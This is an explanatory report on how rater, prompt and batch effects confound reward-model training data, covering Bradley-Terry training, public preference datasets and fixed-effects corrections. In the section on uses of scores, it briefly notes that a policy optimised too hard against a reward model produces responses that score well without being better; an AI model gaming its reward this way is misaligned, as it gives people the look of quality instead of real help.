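# Confounding by rater, prompt and batch in reward model training data

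## How preference data and reward models are made

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (what someone wrote to an AI system) and a response (what the system wrote back) and outputs a single score. Developers train it on human judgments of responses and use it in place of human judges, because training a language model requires far more judgments than people can supply. The raters who make the original judgments may be paid annotators or users of a product.

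A rater's label depends on the response, the rater's habits and tastes, the prompt, and the batch. A batch is a set of labels collected together that shares a period, a recruitment wave, instructions, an interface or a response-generating model. When the rater, prompt or batch varies along with the kinds of response that raters saw, training can attribute an effect of these circumstances to the response. Statisticians call this confounding. Whether it can arise in a dataset, and whether anyone could detect it afterwards, depends largely on how the dataset's makers collected the labels.

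Reward models take their present form from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

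### From a prompt to a stored label

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers collected the labels in PRISM, a public dataset. Each participant chose a type of conversation (about anything, about something tied to their values, or about something controversial) and typed an opening prompt. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, then replied. The researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-scoring model carried on the conversation alone, and in later turns the participant rated two replies from that model.

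By the second turn, then, the "prompt" is the whole conversation so far, and this participant's own words and choices have shaped it.

Other collectors differ at nearly every step. Some give raters a ready-made prompt, and some use a single language model to write all the responses. Lambert reports that training teams prefer responses from the current family of the model they are training, so the source tends to change as the model does. Commercial vendors deliver the labels in weekly batches, and teams expect to discard more of the early data while they and the vendor are still defining the task.

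The instructions given to raters also determine what a label measures. In *HelpSteer*, which introduces an NVIDIA dataset of the same name, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave raters written criteria for every level of the scale and a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) told raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. Two Community Alignment raters who disagree may therefore both be right, whereas a disagreement in HelpSteer may mean that one rater misread the criteria.

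Dataset builders usually clean raters' judgments before storing them, sometimes heavily. For *HelpSteer2*, the successor to HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) assigned at least three raters to each response and added two more when the first three differed widely. They kept the three ratings that agreed best, the vendor removed the work of raters who were consistently out of line with others, and the team dropped responses whose ratings still differed by more than two points. This removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of that rise, but so does the filter, because it selects for agreement. Such a filter cannot easily distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual taste.

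### Ratings and preference pairs

A rating is a score that a rater gives to one response on a fixed scale. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks which one the rater preferred. Reward models for language models mostly learn from pairs.

Ratings are cheaper to collect than pairwise comparisons when each prompt has many responses. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, and eight responses need eight ratings or 28 comparisons. The HelpSteer team chose ratings for this reason. Kirk and colleagues point out that ratings also hold more information, because they can be turned into a ranking, while a ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses were. They concede that placing a response on a scale is harder than picking a winner, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

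In practice the two formats overlap. Many collectors show two responses and ask how strongly the rater prefers one. Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale of this kind for HH-RLHF, an early and widely used public dataset, and Lambert notes that they reduced the answers to binary labels before training. Ratings can also be converted into preference pairs. If a PRISM participant rates four replies at 80, 55, 55 and 20, the ratings give five preference pairs and one tie. A rater who only picks the best of four replies gives three pairs, the winner against each loser, and leaves the order of the losers unknown.

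Turning ratings into pairs is safest when the same person rated both responses. If a generous rater gives one response a 4 and a strict rater gives the other a 3, the resulting pair may reflect a difference between the raters rather than the responses. In HelpSteer2, each rater scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, and the paper reports that the scores were better calibrated against each other as a result.

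### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that links its scores to the choices raters make. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score. The model then states:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a score gap of 1 gives 73 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out.

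The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. Training adjusts the whole so as to reduce the loss on each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

Suppose the model scores one reply at 1.4 and another at 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The update pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. An unexpected label therefore pushes the scores almost three times as hard here as an expected one (0.73 against 0.27). Developers usually train on the data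 only once, to avoid overfitting.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that choices reflect it with some noise. It has no term for the rater. If 73 of 100 raters prefer y to y′, the best-fitting gap in strength is about 1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards y or 73 firmly prefer y and 27 just as firmly prefer y′. In the second case, the split comes from differences between raters, not noise, and the single score averages over them.

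A reward model can also learn from ratings directly. Wang and colleagues trained the HelpSteer2 reward model to predict five ratings per response (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4) by minimising the squared error. Such a model has to match the level of each rating as well as the gaps between ratings, so anything that shifts the level, including who the rater was, affects what it learns. They argue that ratings give the model more information than binary choices do, and credit some of their results to this. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank a better response above a worse one, a Llama 3 70B model scored 88.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9 percent after training on HH-RLHF. The rating format can't fully explain this difference, because the same base model scored only 66.1 percent after training on the original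 HelpSteer, which also consists of ratings. The responses, the raters and the amount of checking all changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

RLHF proper uses the reward model to train a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is only a proxy for what people want, and that optimising too hard for it produces responses that score well without being better. Errors in the reward model matter more here than in picking the best response, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises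 the score, whether or not it improves the response.

Developers also filter data by scoring a large pool of responses to many different prompts and keeping, say, the top 30 percent for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, observe that filtering, unlike picking the best response to a single prompt, depends on how scores compare between prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the ranking within that prompt, but it can change which responses the filter keeps.

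### What a record holds and what the reward model sees

A stored label can include metadata as well as text. In PRISM, each rated response is stored with its score, the turn number, the type of conversation, the name of the model that wrote it, and a pseudonymous participant ID that links to a survey about that person. The conversation's record adds the date and time it ended and how long it took. A collector could also log the delivery batch, the interface version and the order of the responses on the screen. These details are easy to lose. For instance, PRISM numbers the responses within a turn at random, so the numbering can't be used to tell which one the participant saw first.

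Datasets vary widely in how much information they publish about their users and conversations. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) counts 77 pieces of information about each user in PRISM and 28 in Community Alignment. It counts another 14 about conversations, turns and responses in PRISM, and none in Community Alignment.

The reward model normally receives no record of where its data came from. Its input is the text of the prompt and the response, and its target is the label. Some information about the source still reaches it, because the label reflects the rater's habits and the text can reveal its source. Verhoeven and colleagues note that the input omits the generating model's name but still contains its style.

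### Four public datasets

Much of the public evidence on confounding comes from a handful of datasets whose designs differ in ways that matter.

PRISM contains 68,371 rated responses from 8,011 conversations, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, and 1,396 of them rated responses.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 judgments from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, gathered in two waves during 2025. In each judgment, one annotator picked the best of four responses, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At least ten annotators judged the same four responses for 2,582 of the prompts.

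HelpSteer contains 37,120 rated responses. A single model wrote all of them, four for each prompt. About half of the prompts came from the data vendor Scale AI and the rest from templates.

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") contains 169,352 English comparisons. For each one, a rater chatted with a model and chose between two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues list the dataset as not disaggregated, meaning its labels cannot be traced to individual raters.

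| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged | Public rater IDs | One rater for all responses to a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The raters | 1,396 crowdworkers | Yes, pseudonymous | Yes |
| Community Alignment | The researchers, using a language model, and the raters | 3,603 paid annotators | Yes | Yes, and some prompts have ten or more such raters |
| HelpSteer | A vendor, and templates | About 200 US annotators | None described | Not required; raters scored each response on its own |
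| HH-RLHF | The raters | 115 annotators | No | Yes |

In PRISM and HH-RLHF, only the person who wrote a prompt judged the responses to it. If responses to prompts about religion get low scores, the topic may be hard for language models, or the people who raise it may be strict, and we cannot tell which from a single prompt. PRISM partly addresses this problem because different people sometimes asked the same thing. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and across clusters of this kind, people's preferences still differed. HH-RLHF has no public rater IDs, so the same comparison is not possible. The shared prompts in Community Alignment allow a direct comparison of raters, because the prompt and the responses stay fixed while the rater changes.

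## When a rater, prompt or batch is a confounder

A confounder is something that affects both which responses people judge and how they judge them. In the earlier case of low scores on prompts about religion, a rater's faith would be a confounder if it influenced both what they asked and how strictly they scored the answers.

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates confounding with bookshelves. People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because higher income and education lead to both more books and better dental care. Buying bookshelves would not improve anyone's gums. In preference data, the response corresponds to the bookshelves, and the causal question is how the label would have changed if the same people had judged a different response.

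Statisticians traditionally called a variable a confounder if it preceded the exposure and was associated with both the exposure and the outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) rejects this definition because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none. It instead defines a confounder as a member of at least one set of variables for which adjusting for the whole set removes all confounding, but adjusting for the set with any member dropped does not.

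So it is a mistake to adjust for every variable in a dataset's metadata. This is clearest for variables that arise after the judgment, such as whether a label survived a filter that removes labels with high disagreement. A divisive response survives mainly when its raters happen to share a taste, so raters and responses are linked among the surviving labels even if the collector had matched them at random.

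### Ana and Ben

Suppose a terse response has a quality of 0 and a detailed one a quality of 1. Every rating equals 5 + quality + leniency, where leniency is a constant that a rater adds to every score. Ana's leniency is +2 and Ben's is −2. Ana mostly rates terse responses and Ben mostly rates detailed ones.

| | Ana (+2) | Ben (−2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 8 ratings of 7 | 2 ratings of 3 | 6.2 |
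| Detailed | 2 ratings of 8 | 8 ratings of 4 | 4.8 |

Both raters score detailed responses one point higher than terse ones, yet the averages put detailed responses 1.4 points lower. The bias is the leniency gap multiplied by the difference in assignment shares. Ana gave 20 percent of the ratings for detailed responses and 80 percent of those for terse ones, so:

bias = 4 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −2.4

Adding this bias to the true difference of +1 gives −1.4. The bias would be zero if Ana and Ben were equally lenient, which would make the first factor zero, or if they had split both kinds of response evenly, which would make the second factor zero. With more than two raters, the bias is found by multiplying each rater's leniency by the difference between that rater's shares of the two kinds of response, then summing over all raters.

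Even ten thousand ratings in these proportions would leave detailed responses 1.4 points behind, with a narrower margin of error. A reward model that learns to predict the ratings from the text alone would score terse responses higher. Preference pairs made without regard to who gave the ratings would also favor terse responses. A randomly drawn rating of a terse response is higher than one of a detailed response 64 percent of the time, although neither rater ever prefers a terse response. Comparing each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores would recover the true difference.

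### Noise, differences in taste, and shortcuts

Random noise in labels does not depend on which responses a rater sees. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73 percent of the time, but raters press the wrong button 10 percent of the time. The preferred response then wins about 68 percent of the comparisons. The measured gap is too narrow, but the order is right, and more labels make it more certain.

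In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgments shift under stressful working conditions. If the shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they add noise, which averaging reduces. If stress pushes judgments in one direction over a long period, averaging doesn't remove the bias, even when the raters are independent of each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect. They call it a confound, using the term more broadly than this report does. Stress that affects every label equally changes what the labels measure, but it confounds a comparison of responses only if raters see different responses under stress than at other times.

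People may also really differ in what they like. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, meaning that the same exposure has different effects in different groups. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men and raises it by half in women. A perfect experiment would find both effects. If Ana valued detail and Ben disliked it, random assignment would not remove that disagreement, and the average effect of detail would depend on how many people resembled each of them. In the example above, they differ only in leniency. Detail is worth one point to both, so leniency does not modify its effect.

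A variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier. This happens when raters with a particular taste also tend to see particular responses.

The third thing to distinguish is a shortcut, a feature of the text that predicts labels in the training data without being a reason for the preference. Length is the usual example. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) calls it a confounding factor, but whether it is one depends on the question. In a study of how much accuracy matters to raters, length confounds the effect of accuracy if accurate responses tend to be long. It cannot confound a comparison of which of two whole responses people prefer, because it is part of each response. Assigning raters at random removes the bias in the Ana and Ben example but leaves accuracy and length as strongly correlated as before. Separating their effects requires responses in which the two vary independently.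 Confounding by rater can also turn a harmless feature into a shortcut, as it does with terseness in Ana and Ben's ratings.

### Assumptions for a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when a preference dataset can be used to infer how a rater would label responses they did not see. They model the prompt x and the two responses y and y′ as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Each rater has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses, including those the rater never sees. Capital letters stand for what the rater actually received. Three assumptions are together sufficient for this inference.

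- **Consistency:** L = L(X; Y, Y′). The recorded label is the one the rater would give to exactly this prompt and pair. The assumption fails if one text reaches raters in different versions, say with its formatting displayed on some screens and as raw symbols on others.
- **Unconfoundedness:** L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′). What a rater would prefer has no connection with what the rater was shown.
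- **Positivity:** 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1. Every prompt and pair has some chance of reaching a rater, and none is certain to.

Under these assumptions, the average label for a particular prompt and pair equals the average it would have if every rater had judged it.

Positivity cannot hold literally for language, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that labels depend on a smaller set of underlying features, and require that every combination of those features can occur. Even this requirement is hard to meet. For example, complete answers are seldom succinct, so most datasets contain little evidence of how raters would weigh completeness against succinctness.

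Unconfoundedness can fail when, for example, medical experts write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Their expertise therefore affects both the responses and the labels.

A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose experts prefer the detailed answer 80 percent of the time and everyone else prefers it 40 percent of the time. Experts are a tenth of the population but write and label nine-tenths of the niche medical prompts. The detailed answer wins 76 percent of the labels on those prompts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the whole population judged the same pairs, it would win 44 percent.

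Comparing only responses that the same person judged helps in the case of Ana and Ben, but not here. Every label in this example already comes from one person comparing both answers, which cancels out any leniency but not the experts' taste.

When a characteristic of the rater confounds the data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace unconfoundedness and positivity with versions that hold among raters who share that characteristic. If the characteristic is expertise, for example, both experts and non-experts must have some chance of seeing every kind of response. This condition is called overlap, and it fails when, for instance, the raters who judge helpfulness write only requests for assistance and the raters who judge harmlessness write only provocations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also simulate this case.

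### Four ways of collecting labels

When lenient raters are assigned at random, there is no confounding. Leniency still affects the scores, but it is unrelated to the responses, so it adds only random error. If a coin flip decides whether Ana or Ben rates each response, the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of response has a standard error of about 0.9 with ten ratings of each kind, nearly as large as the true difference of 1. With 1,000 ratings of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.09. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. Having a representative population matters as much as random allocation, because randomising within a pool of raters does not make the pool resemble anyone else.

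**Specialists handled the hard prompts.** *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, made by annotators chosen for their knowledge of the material. They needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Each prompt had at least three annotators, and each annotator compared both responses, so a specialist's leniency cannot favour one response over the other.

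The pool of raters is confounded with the kind of prompt, which affects any comparison across the dataset's subsets. Annotators of the multilingual prompts gave judgments clustered near "no difference", while annotators of the general, science and code prompts mostly called one response clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Translated supplied the multilingual annotators and Scale AI supplied the rest, and Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly. Or the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

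The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's annotators judged those firmly, which suggests that the vendor caused the difference. But the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset also drew on ShareGPT, and its labels were hedged. The multilingual annotators were also told to penalise answers in the wrong language. The vendor, annotators, prompts and instructions all changed together, so we can't tell from the labels which of them caused the difference.

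**When users judge answers to their own prompts**, confounding is possible if the people who ask about a topic differ in taste from those who don't. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether participants' age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topics they raised, allowing for the type of conversation. Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant, compared with about one percent expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. The link is loose, since people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. Preferences also differed on shared prompts, so both halves of the definition of a confounder hold.

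Since each participant rated all the replies to a prompt, a participant's leniency cancels out when those replies are compared. Participants' tastes can still confound the results, and topic can confound comparisons between groups of people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject one model might handle poorly. Men would then appear to dislike that model, when the difference was due to the topic. To reduce this problem, they compared models on a subset of 6,669 conversations in which each participant had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

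In PRISM, only the model that wins the first turn continues to later turns, so its ratings there come entirely from people who already liked it.

If a new batch differs from the old one only in the model that writes the responses, a change in ratings is the effect of the new model, and there is no confounding. Usually other things change as well. Suppose Ana rated everything from the old model and Ben rates everything from the new one. The difference in shares is then as large as it can be, and the bias is the whole leniency gap, 4 × (0 − 1) = −4. Overlap has failed, and no calculation on these ratings can separate Ben's effect from the new model's.

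Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found a milder case in ratings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. The firm used the ratings to evaluate the agent rather than to train a reward model, but the confounding works the same way. Reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, while the firm was updating the agent. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, so scoring half of each later batch lowered the batch average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores looked flat, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

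The adjustment was possible because the first reviewer had scored every batch and the second had worked on nine of them. It also requires that reviewers received interviews without regard to difficulty, and that neither became stricter or more lenient over time.

### Whose judgment the model should predict

Whether a dataset is confounded depends on the estimand, the quantity that someone wants to estimate. In the medical example, 76 percent is far too high for the general public, who would choose the detailed answer 44 percent of the time. For a developer who wants to please whoever sends niche medical prompts, 76 percent is correct without adjustment. For a product sold only to doctors, the correct figure is 80 percent, and the few labels from other people make the estimate too low. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, consider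 choosing the estimand a more basic problem for statisticians than fitting a richer model.

A developer may also want ratings to follow a set of guidelines rather than any group's preferences. If the guidelines require answers that a lay reader can follow, an expert who favors jargon is making an error, no matter how many experts do the same. This error confounds the comparison if experts also see different responses than other raters do. Assigning responses to raters at random would prevent the confounding, but it would not make the experts follow the guidelines.

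Guidelines have to be detailed to create a standard of this kind. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 73.9 percent among annotators asked for their personal view, 72.5 percent among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7 percent among those given detailed guidelines. A brief instruction to apply a standard therefore produced no more agreement than asking for opinions.

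*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) connects the choice to the role that developers give their raters. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or a community's views, or have the authority to decide on behalf of a population. In the first role, disagreement is noise and high agreement is a sign of quality. When raters represent a population, they need to be a representative sample, and the data should record their disagreement. A filter that discards disputed labels, like the one for HelpSteer2, therefore suits raters who extend the developers' judgment, but it removes disagreement that should be kept when raters represent a population.

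When developers pool all raters' labels without choosing an estimand, the training method determines it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If all pairs are compared equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 70 percent because it wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, it would rank A first.

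## Comparing within groups by fixed effects and matching

Simple arithmetic can remove leniency from a comparison of responses, even when nobody knows how lenient each rater is. It works if ratings follow an additive model, in which the circumstances of a rating only raise or lower it by a constant:

rating = r(x, y) + rater term + prompt term + batch term + noise

Here r(x, y) is what the reward model should learn, and the rater term is the rater's leniency. The prompt term raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. The batch term does the same for every label in a batch, for example because one week's instructions encouraged high scores.

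Labels that share a rater, prompt, batch or some combination of these form a stratum. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each stratum. An analyst can estimate the constants or cancel them, and in both cases only differences within a stratum affect the result.

### Subtracting each rater's mean

Each of Ana's ratings contains Ana's leniency exactly once, and so does Ana's mean rating. Subtracting the mean therefore removes it:

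rating − Ana's mean rating = (r − Ana's mean r) + (noise − Ana's mean noise)

Ana gave eight 7s and two 8s, which average 7.2. Ben gave two 3s and eight 4s, which average 3.8. After subtraction, the ratings look like this:

| | Ana (minus 7.2) | Ben (minus 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 8 ratings of −0.2 | 2 ratings of −0.8 |
| Detailed | 2 ratings of +0.8 | 8 ratings of +0.2 |

Each column now shows the true difference of +1, but averaging along the rows still gives the wrong difference, 0.64 (−0.32 for terse responses and +0.32 for detailed ones). Ana rated mostly terse responses and Ben mostly detailed ones, so their means differ partly because of quality. Subtracting those means removed some of the quality difference along with the difference in leniency.

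The remedy is to centre the description of the responses in the same way. Code a detailed response as 1 and a terse one as 0. The average code is 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Subtracting these averages gives −0.2 and +0.8 for Ana's responses and −0.8 and +0.2 for Ben's, which are exactly the centred ratings. The within-stratum estimator is the slope that relates the two:

slope = sum of (centred code × centred rating) / sum of (centred code)² = 3.2 / 3.2 = 1

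Centring each rater's scores does not fully remove the confounding by rater, although it appears to. A reward model trained to predict Ana and Ben's centred ratings from the text alone would estimate a gap of 0.64. To recover the gap of 1, the training loss has to centre the model's own scores by rater as well, or fit a constant for each rater alongside the model.

Statisticians fit such constants with dummy variables, which are columns of ones and zeros that mark who gave each rating:

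rating = β × detailed + A × (1 if Ana, otherwise 0) + B × (1 if Ben, otherwise 0)

Least squares gives β = 1, A = 7 and B = 3, which reproduces all 20 ratings. Dummies and full centring always give the same β in a linear model. For any value of β, the best A is Ana's mean rating minus β times Ana's share of detailed responses, and substituting this into the equation gives the centred version. Centring takes less computation when there are thousands of raters. Greene (2004) points out in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models* that the size of the computation then depends on the number of features, not the number of groups.

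The constant A is the sum of the baseline, 5, and Ana's leniency, +2. Raising the baseline by one point and lowering both raters' leniency by one point would leave every rating unchanged. We can therefore infer from the data that Ana is 4 points more lenient than Ben, but not how lenient either is in absolute terms.

Prompts can have constants too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a reward model's squared error on one prompt's responses into the error in the gaps between their scores and the error in their mean score. Training only on the error in the gaps is equivalent to giving each prompt its own constant.

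### One rater, two responses

When one rater scores two responses to the same prompt in the same session, there is no need to calculate a mean:

rating of y = r(x, y) + rater term + prompt term + batch term + noise

rating of y′ = r(x, y′) + rater term + prompt term + batch term + noise′

difference = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + noise − noise′

All three terms cancel. Ana's 8 and 7 give the same difference as Ben's 4 and 3.

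If the rater picks the response that seems better, and the difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, the chance of picking y is sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). This is the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it similarly in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Annotator A judges each response by its true value plus a personal bias b(x, y, A), and chooses the one with the higher total. Any part of the bias that is the same for both responses cancels out. They assume that the remaining difference in bias is a new random draw for each comparison, from one logistic distribution shared by all annotators. The model therefore allows for any amount of leniency, but treats an annotator's lasting preference for long or cautious answers as noise.

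The cancellation does not depend on the logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues also work through normally distributed noise, which leads to an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Its curve is slightly different, but the probability still depends only on the gap between the two responses.

Paired data cannot identify a constant added to both responses' rewards, because it cancels in the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of the labels unchanged, so only the difference between two responses' rewards is identifiable. If one reward model scores two answers to a question at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 11 and 10, any label on that pair is equally likely under both models.

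Some effects of the prompt remain even when responses to the same prompt are compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts seldom have purely additive effects, and give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Suppose a response's score falls by the square of its distance from the ideal conciseness, which is 3 for summaries and 1 for stories. A response with a conciseness of 3 then beats one with a conciseness of 1 by 4 points if the task is a summary, and loses by 4 if it is a story. The gap depends on the prompt, so a reward model needs the prompt to predict it.

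### The conditional logit likelihood

Economists and epidemiologists use the same formula under other names. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveys models of how people choose one of several alternatives, such as occupations or routes to work. In the most convenient of them, the multinomial logit, each alternative j has a value v(j) and people choose it with probability:

P(j) = exp(v(j)) / (sum of exp(v(k)) over all alternatives k)

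With two alternatives, this reduces to sigmoid(v(1) − v(2)). Adding a constant c to every value multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the probability doesn't change. In the Community Alignment labels, an annotator picks the best of four responses, so anything that raises all four values equally also cancels.

The logit formula can predict the wrong shares when there are more than two alternatives. McFadden's survey describes people who are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a second bicycle in another colour should divide the bicycle share in two and leave the pony with 50 percent, but the formula gives each of the three a third. It fails because the choice between pony and bicycle reflects lasting tastes, and a taste for bicycles applies to both bicycles. Two near-copies among four responses would cause the same error.

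Chamberlain (1980), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, considers a different situation, in which each group has its own constant and several yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose Ana and Ben never compare responses, and instead give each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down:

P(thumbs up) = sigmoid(r + rater's constant)

Subtracting means no longer works, because the constant is inside the sigmoid. Chamberlain's solution is to condition on the number of positive outcomes in the group. Take two responses from the same rater, and look only at cases where exactly one got a thumbs up. The ratio of the two ways this can happen is:

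P(up, down) / P(down, up) = exp(r₁ + constant) / exp(r₂ + constant) = exp(r₁ − r₂)

When a rater gives exactly one of the two responses a thumbs up, the first response receives it with probability sigmoid(r₁ − r₂). Suppose Ana's constant is +2, Ben's is −2, and the first response is better by 1 (r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0). Ana gives exactly one thumbs up to about 16 percent of such pairs, and Ben to about 32 percent. Within those pairs, each of them gives it to the better response 73 percent of the time.

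The manual for Stata's *clogit*, a command in a widely used statistics program, explains that biostatisticians call this method conditional logistic regression for matched groups, while economists call it a fixed-effects logit. The calculation is identical. For a group with k positive outcomes, the likelihood is:

exp(total score of the k positive members) / (sum of exp(total score) over every possible set of k members)

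A preference pair is a group of two with one chosen response (k = 1). The numerator is exp(r(chosen)) and the denominator is exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected)), so the likelihood is sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Developers train reward models by minimizing its negative logarithm. Each comparison is its own stratum, and the reward model replaces the linear formula that *clogit* would fit. A developer who trains on pairs that were each judged by one rater therefore already uses a fixed effect for each combination of rater, prompt and session, without estimating those effects.

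The same algebra removes the effect of anything that is constant within a group, so some questions can't be answered this way. In an example about union membership, *clogit* drops race from the model because each person's race is the same in every observation. Preference pairs can show whether doctors care more about detail than other raters do, but not whether doctors are stricter, because the rater's profession is the same for both responses.

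Chamberlain's conditioning method discards pairs with two thumbs up or two thumbs down, whereas a forced choice between two responses always produces one winner. His method also depends on the logistic curve. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, cite a later proof by Chamberlain that, with two outcomes per group, only the logistic model allows estimates to improve at the usual statistical rate as groups are added. In a side-by-side comparison, the constants cancel in the rater's own judgment, so the cancellation does not depend on the curve.

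Dano and colleagues also give a general rule that weights that remove the constants from numerical ratings will remove them from yes-or-no labels too, as long as every weight is −1, 0 or 1. This limits how a collector can correct for raters who steadily become stricter during a session. With numerical ratings at three evenly spaced times, the combination first − 2 × second + third removes both the rater's leniency and the drift. The rule excludes the weight of −2, so yes-or-no labels need a fourth time point and the combination first − second − third + fourth.

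### What remains after the constants cancel

A term cancels only if it adds the same amount to both responses. Several habits of raters do something else.

| Rater's habit | Effect on the judgment | What is left in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Adds a constant to every response | Nothing |
| Taste | Adds w × length, for example | w × the difference in length |
| Scale use | Multiplies quality by a slope s | s × the gap in quality |
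| Preference for one side | Adds d to the response on the left | d, for or against the better response |
| Tie threshold | Reports a tie if the gap is below t | t still decides which pairs have a winner |

A rater's taste can reverse a comparison between two responses. If the detailed response is better by 1 point but Ben deducts 2 points for its length, he prefers the terse one.

Scale use distorts numerical differences more than choices. If Ana spreads her scores twice as widely as Ben, her difference between two responses is twice as large, but both raters still put the same response first. A rater's slope affects choices when it changes the size of the gap relative to the noise. Sun and colleagues model annotators' ability as a multiplier on the gap. When the multiplier is zero, the labels are coin flips, and as it grows, they approach perfect accuracy.

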